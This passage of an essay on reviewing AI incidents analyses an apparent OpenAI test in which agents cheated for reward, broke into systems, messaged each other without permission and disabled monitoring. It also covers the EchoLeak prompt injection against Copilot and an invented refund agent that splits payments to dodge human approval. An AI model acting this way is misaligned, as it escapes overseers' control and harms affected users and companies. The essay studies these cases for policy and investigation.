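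They did have advantages. OpenAI did not pay them, and it invited them back twice when their data proved incomplete. An early set of transcripts contained only about 30% of the relevant activity, compared with over 90% in the final set. The flash crash investigators had trading records but no written reasoning like that in the transcripts.

### OpenAI's "warning shot"

Only OpenAI could explain where the behavior came from. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) lists four patterns: cheating for reward, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission and adopting other agents' goals.

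Training had strengthened some of this behavior. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. OpenAI found that agents tampered with their surroundings and shared data with each other increasingly often during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack. It believes the unauthorized communication came from exercises in which it had taught models to work together.

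The choice of tasks mattered too. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Comparing them with the other 700 gives

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47.

An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. This is strong evidence that impossible tasks led agents to the board. OpenAI could have reduced the danger by removing those tasks or by giving agents an acceptable way to stop.

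OpenAI also admitted that it had not run its usual monitors on these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had already used its knowledge of the incident to make its monitors better at detecting such behavior.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. The phrase fairly describes what agents can now do, but it implies that the warning came in July. In its technical report, OpenAI blamed a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents, though its own timeline makes it hard to accept that this combination was unexpected.

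| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI staff found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not understand how significant the board was |
| June 27 | Suspicious network activity, which they traced to an ExploitGym test and the message board | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
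| July 5 | Agents had taken control of the software library, which had crashed | They took the library offline, fixed some weaknesses and resumed testing on July 7 |

All three ingredients had already come together by June 27. The agents rebuilt their message board on July 8, one day after testing resumed.

In its technical report of August 26, OpenAI wrote that some early signs "could have triggered an earlier response", which is a statement about causes. In a blog post published the same day, it accepted some blame by writing that they "should have". Reporters also drew different conclusions. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concentrated on the company's failure to act, while CyberScoop reported that OpenAI saw the breach as a failure of alignment (making models pursue what their developers intend) as much as one of security.

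OpenAI shut down the research model that had led the attack, paused some training and required monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in training or tests. Responders are now expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. This rule is probably the most useful change, because staff can follow it without predicting what the agents will do next. It would have put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted the June test to continue. OpenAI is also rewarding models for reporting that a task is broken, which gives them an alternative to cheating.

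Between July and August, OpenAI's explanation moved from what its AI had done to how the company had trained and supervised it. No single author in the financial cases shifted blame so clearly from a machine to its designer. But OpenAI had barely begun its investigation in July, so it may have changed its emphasis only because it had learned more.

### California's case

State officials blamed OpenAI from the start. A coalition of 15 states demanded answers, and the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office announced that the company had "released" an experimental model without adequate safeguards. This was wrong about the main model, which OpenAI never intended to release. The mistake matters because a rule requiring safety checks only before public release would not have prevented this break-in.

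California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, went further and sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled the public about its safety practices, ignored warning signs and failed to monitor its experiments. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company "put growth and speed ahead of safety". His office makes the economic case for liability in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), arguing that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments.

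The SEC could accuse Knight of breaking a rule written for firms like it. Bonta relies on broader laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, and he wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. He is also asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted 80 violations against both, the total would be

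80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. The total could be much larger if the court counted every person whom OpenAI had misled. Either way, an order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than the fine.

California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security, as Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. That is too strong if it means that someone should have predicted an attack by 700 agents on this particular company. But by July 7, OpenAI's staff had seen agents escape their isolation, communicate and take over software meant to help contain them. That was enough to know that restarting the test was dangerous, even without knowing who would be attacked next. Staff had also correctly traced an alert to the test in June, so this warning was not apparent only in hindsight.

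OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. If true, that is a good reason for industry-wide rules, but a weak defense of the decision to resume this test, because OpenAI made that decision alone.

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of hiding how often such incidents happen. According to Xinhua, the state alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had made only 27 of these incidents public. No court has tested this claim.

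Bonta also used OpenAI's own disclosures against it. Boone reports that Bonta cited the company's announcement in October that agents had disabled monitoring, and research it later published on how more capable models become harder to supervise. OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably conclude that it should publish less, but the state's complaint about the missing cases makes silence risky too.

So far, no individual has taken the blame. OpenAI did not name the on-call staff who let the June test continue, and California is suing only the company. Few people have blamed the makers of the software library, which had a flaw nobody knew about, or the Hugging Face users whose login details were public. Both groups contributed to the break-in, but neither chose to run the test.

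### Explanation or excuse?

Blaming the model for the Hugging Face break-in is more informative than blaming the router for Knight's losses, because the agents' reasoning helps explain why they chose that target, why most of them joined and what made a few refuse. Someone designing the next test could use those details. But blaming only the model excuses OpenAI, which had rewarded similar cheating, set impossible tasks and left its monitors off.

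The claim that the company should have foreseen the attack has the opposite weakness, because it helps explain why nobody stopped the agents but not why they attacked. California could win its case without anyone learning why an agent would treat another agent's "GO" as permission. The claim supports better monitoring and a duty to stop a test, while the investigators' findings support changes to the tasks and the training. OpenAI's August repairs included both kinds of change, and both were needed.

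A company can act before it has a full explanation. OpenAI, for example, can put the controls out of its agents' reach without first knowing what led them to disable monitoring in the cases it reported in October.

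## How should AI incidents be reviewed?

OpenAI, the outside investigators it invited and California's lawyers each explained the Hugging Face break-in. None was a public body whose only job is to find out why incidents happen, like those aviation has had for decades.

### Explanation first, liability elsewhere

International air accident investigations follow Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, a treaty whose standards the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) maintains. Annex 13, as quoted in SKYbrary's *ICAO Laws and Regulations* (2022), makes prevention the "sole objective" of an investigation and rules out attempts to "apportion blame or liability". Courts and regulators can still do that, but ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) requires their proceedings to be separate from the investigation. According to an ICAO fact sheet, the country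 in charge should publish its final report within twelve months if possible, and otherwise issue a progress statement on each anniversary of the accident.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, must investigate every civil aviation accident and determine the probable cause. In other kinds of transport, it investigates only significant accidents. The NTSB describes safety recommendations as its most important product.

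The Board has limited resources, so it invites "parties" to help, including manufacturers, airlines and the Federal Aviation Administration. A party must have had people or products involved in the accident and be able to supply qualified staff. Kreindler's *Circuit Court Rules NTSB Crash Investigation Findings Not Subject to Judicial Review*, a law firm's article, objects that these parties are very often the companies that victims will sue. This conflict of interest is real, but excluding the maker of a new engine would also exclude most of the people who understand it.

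Federal law stops lawyers from using any part of the Board's report in a lawsuit for damages. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a case in which one side wanted to use only the factual findings, and the court still threw the report out. The ban covers the report containing the Board's conclusion about probable cause, but courts may admit purely factual material from the investigation, as Cranfill Sumner's *What Information From an NTSB Report Is Admissible Evidence in Court* explains. Victims can therefore still prove their case.

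Automated trading never had an equivalent of aviation's system for investigating accidents. After Knight's accident, the SEC explained the failure and punished the firm in the same document. Governments could copy most of the aviation model for AI: an independent investigator, a stated purpose of prevention, help from the companies involved, and a ban on using the final report in court.

Other parts of the aviation system would be harder to transfer to AI. A plane crash is hard to hide, but an AI failure can stay inside a company, so an AI investigator would depend on a duty to report. Aircraft of one type fly for decades, but a company may replace a model within months, so a report that took a year might explain a system nobody uses. There would be far too many minor failures to investigate them all, so the investigator would have to choose, as the NTSB does outside aviation. Annex 13 gives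 the country where the aircraft was built a role and lets countries with many victims send an expert, according to Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*. No such treaty covers a model that a company trains in one country and hospitals use in another.

AI incidents are easier to investigate than plane crashes in one respect, because investigators can often run the same model again on the same inputs.

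### What the reporting laws collect

California's SB 53, enacted on September 29, 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines four kinds of incident:

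- Someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such deception.

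The Hugging Face break-in might not qualify. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and no one has estimated the damage at anywhere near $1 billion, so deception is the only remaining ground. Many agents did try to deceive, but OpenAI could argue that they targeted a test's scorer, not the company's safety controls, and that this did not make a catastrophe materially more likely.

A developer that reports an incident must give the date, the reason it qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The developer doesn't have to state the cause, though it may amend the report when it learns more. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 1, 2027, the state will publish a yearly summary without names. Outsiders may learn from it how many incidents there were, but it probably won't have enough detail to help them prevent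 others.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses California's definition but shortens the main deadline to three days. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will have the power to write detailed rules. According to the insurance publisher IRMI, a report must contain the same four items as in California. The shorter deadline will help officials respond to an emergency, but a company is unlikely to understand a learned behavior in that time. The new office could fix this by requiring a second report on causes.

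The European Union comes closest to collecting explanations of AI incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the EU's AI Act with other reporting schemes. The act defines a "serious incident" by the harm done, such as a death, serious damage to property or a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. On the European Commission's template, companies first give the "likely cause", then give the definitive root cause in a final report.

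The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI companies signed on September 29, 2026, covers controls, not incidents. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers: controls on the models, an internal team to check them, an external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to oversee everyone else. The companies later agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

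| Scheme | Deadline | What it collects about causes |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | A short description, with no required field for the cause |
| RAISE Act (New York) | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The same as California |
| AI Act (European Union) | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | The likely cause first, then a root cause |
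| White House accord | Auditor hired by December 31, 2026; minimum standards in place by January 31, 2027 | Nothing directly, though an auditor may find weak controls |

Apart from the deception clause in California and New York, these laws generally apply only after harm has occurred. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely used system for reporting AI near misses, although industries with mature safety practices routinely collect such reports. If OpenAI had been required to report June's warning signs outside the company, it might have faced harder questions about restarting the ExploitGym test.

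### What investigators would need to see

Public databases such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor draw largely on news articles, and their entries lack the records that would show why a system failed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of a Korean chatbot that insulted minorities. The AI Incident Database labelled the cause "distributional bias", meaning roughly that the training data was skewed. With more evidence, an investigator might have learned whether the company's instructions to the people rating the chatbot's answers had caused the problem.

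Newer methods have the same weakness. Simon Mylius has used language models to infer possible causes from incident reports and arrange them in a fault tree, a diagram of how causes combine to produce a failure. This method lists possible causes quickly, but the model cannot identify a cause if the report contains no evidence of it.

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of incidents into three groups. System factors, such as training data or standing instructions, come from development. Contextual factors come from the particular task, tools and information. "Cognitive errors" are visible mistakes in how the agent noticed, interpreted or acted on what it received. Ezell and colleagues use the term without assuming that an agent thinks like a person.

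They apply this to EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. An attacker could send an e-mail with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal private information. The software around the model failed to filter the message (a system factor), and the message was in an inbox that Copilot could read (a contextual factor). The public evidence doesn't show whether Copilot mistook the hidden text for a user's request or recognized it as suspicious and obeyed anyway. In the first case, Microsoft should help the model tell commands from ordinary text, while in the second it should train the model to refuse.

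To decide such questions, Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep the following evidence:

| Evidence | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Activity logs, with times, for the model and the software around it | What the agent received and did, and in what order |
| Users' prompts and the developer's standing instructions | Whether anyone asked for the behavior |
| The model's written reasoning | What it seemed to be trying to do, though such reasoning is not always faithful |
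| Tool versions, permissions, errors and contents before and after use | Whether a tool failed or gave the agent too much access |
| Records of changes to training data, feedback, methods and code | What was new when the trouble began |
| The exact model version, its settings and the "seed" that fixes its random choices | How to run the incident again |

Companies may have deleted much of this before anyone asks for it. In 2025 Anthropic normally kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days, and both Anthropic and OpenAI let some approved customers have nothing stored. If an error stayed hidden as long as AXA Rosenberg's did, almost all the logs that could explain it would be gone by the time it was found. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping records longer when an agent handles money or other sensitive tasks, which is a reasonable compromise with privacy.

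Sidhu and colleagues also warn against relying on automatic detection. They cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents. They ask whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many. California's complaint about OpenAI's undisclosed incidents depends partly on how each side counted.

### A review in five steps

The aviation rules and the proposals for AI suggest a procedure that an outside investigator could use for serious incidents and a company for smaller ones:

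1. Preserve the evidence, including the model version, before anyone installs a repair.
2. Run the system again as it was, then with one factor changed at a time.
3. Classify the failure as a defect, a specification failure, an interaction failure, a learned behavior or a mixture.
4. Look outside the firm for other systems that contributed.
5. Publish the explanation, and leave fault and compensation to a separate process.

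In an invented example, an online shop uses an AI agent, built on a rented model, to handle refunds. The agent can pay up to $200 by itself, and anything larger needs a person's approval. One weekend it receives 1,000 valid-looking claims averaging $900. In 300 cases it pays the customer in several installments of $200 or less, so nobody approves the payments. At an average of $900, these 300 refunds total $270,000.

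On Monday the staff find two possible causes. A coding error on Thursday made the approval tool slow to respond, so the agent may be splitting refunds because it cannot get approval. On Friday the supplier also released a new version of the model, which may have learned in training that avoiding approval closes cases faster.

The shop saves its logs and asks the supplier to keep both model versions. Investigators pick 200 of the weekend's claims at random and replay them with the payments disconnected. They do this four times:

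| What they replayed | Refunds split, out of 200 | Pattern if the tool's defect were the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Everything as it was at the weekend | 60 (30%) | About 60 |
| The approval tool repaired | 56 (28%) | About 0 |
| The previous model version | 4 (2%) | About 60 |
| An added instruction never to split a refund | 10 (5%) | – |

Repairing the tool makes little difference, but going back to the old model almost ends the splitting, which suggests that the cause is in the new version. According to the supplier's records, this version was trained partly on how quickly it closed cases, so learned behavior is the best explanation. Without those records, the investigators could not rule out a simpler change, such as a new standing instruction from the supplier.

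### How chance can mislead investigators

The model's choices are partly random, so some differences between the rows mean nothing. If two sets of n replays produce rates of p₁ and p₂, the margin of error on the difference is roughly

2 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n].

For the repaired tool, the difference is 2 percentage points with a margin of about 9, so the defect may have added anywhere from nothing to 11 points to the rate, but it cannot account for most of the 30%. For the old model, the difference is 28 points with a margin of about 7, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

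Investigators in a hurry might replay only ten claims. Suppose they repair the tool, see one split refund or none, and announce that they have found the cause. If the repair had done nothing and the true rate were still 30%, they would get a result that low about 15% of the time:

0.7¹⁰ + 10 × 0.3 × 0.7⁹ ≈ 0.15.

Detecting rare behavior takes many more replays. If an agent misbehaves in 1% of cases, 100 replays will miss it 37% of the time, and it takes about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A company that reruns an incident a few times and reports that it "could not reproduce the problem" has therefore given little evidence that the problem won't recur.

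Changing one factor at a time can also mislead. If the slow tool and the new model were each enough to cause splitting, fixing only one would leave the splitting rate high, and neither would appear to be a cause. Investigators should also try changing both together. If splitting required both, fixing either would end it, and the shop and the supplier could each blame the other with some justification.

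Randomness by itself also does not prove that a behavior was learned. Power Peg would have repeated its orders every time, but a model given a broken tool may behave differently from one run to the next.

### From the classification to the repair

The shop's failure came mainly from learned behavior, but also from a flaw in the specification. The $200 limit applied to each payment, and a careful reader could have asked what would happen if one customer received five payments.

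This affects which repair to choose. The new instruction reduces splitting to 5%, but another weekend like this would still let through about 50 claims worth $45,000. A limit on total payments to each customer, enforced by the payment system instead of the agent, would stop the splitting whichever model the shop rented. *AIR* (2026) describes software that detects an agent's incident, contains the damage and writes a rule to prevent it from happening again. This speeds up the response, but a rule against splitting refunds could be as narrow as Citigroup's repairs in 2018.

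The investigators then look for causes outside the shop. The agent had split 220 of the 400 claims written by customers' AI assistants (55%), but only 80 of the 600 written by people (13%). Many of the assistants' messages included a sentence offering to accept several smaller payments. When the investigators delete that sentence and replay those claims, the rate falls to about 15%, so the assistants' wording had made splitting much more common.

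The shop cannot tell whether the same assistants are doing this to its competitors. A regulator that receives reports from many shops could tell, if the reports include causes. With only dates and short descriptions, it might have twenty accounts of "unauthorized refunds" and no reason to connect them.

A court could decide separately who pays. It might find that the supplier should have tested whether its model could get around approval, or that the shop should have limited total payments. Both sides could use the logs and hire experts to rerun the replays, but neither could cite the investigators' conclusion as proof of fault.

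### Objections

Companies have too much control over investigations of themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the accord's terms as "police yourselves", and each company will hire its own auditor. Even the independent investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had to accept OpenAI's limits on what they could examine. The NTSB's party system divides the work better, because the company's engineers explain the system but independent investigators choose the questions and write the conclusions. Those investigators would need a legal right to demand evidence, since a company can refuse requests from anyone who lacks one.

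Companies could also use a no-blame investigation to avoid liability, depending on what the law protects. Aviation's ban covers the Board's report but leaves the underlying facts available. After the Uber crash, prosecutors still won a conviction against the driver. An AI law could protect what employees tell investigators while leaving logs, training records and launch decisions open to courts. If the law made everything a company handed over secret, the company would have a strong incentive to hand over its most damaging documents first.

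Trade secrets are a weaker reason to refuse. Investigators can explain what a model did without publishing its weights, and Ezell and colleagues suggest letting them work on the company's premises or through a restricted connection. SB 53 requires developers who redact their published safety documents to describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can, and to keep the full version for five years. Applying the same rule to incident reports would let a later investigator check whether the redacted material was really a trade secret.

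Stopping lawsuits from silencing staff is harder. Ezell and colleagues note that uncertainty about liability can discourage companies from documenting incidents, and the Danish aviation figures suggest that exposure makes people report less. SB 53 strengthens protection for whistleblowers, according to an analysis for the California Legislature, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says New York dropped such protection from its final law. Whistleblower laws mostly help employees who accuse their employer of wrongdoing. An engineer who wants to admit to setting up a reward badly needs protection closer to Denmark's immunity for honest mistakes.

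The most technical objection is that a model may recognize a replay as a test and behave better than it did in real use. The first row of the shop's results is a partial check on this, because the replays produced splitting in 30% of cases, the same rate as on the live weekend. If they had produced 5%, the investigators would have to suspect that the model had noticed the test or that they had failed to recreate something important. They could then make the replay more realistic by using the original times and working copies of the tools.

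A perfect match in that row does not guarantee the others. The instruction never to split refunds might suggest to the model that someone is checking, so the model might follow it more often in the replay than with real customers. The shop should therefore keep counting split refunds after the repair, for at least as many claims as the investigators replayed.
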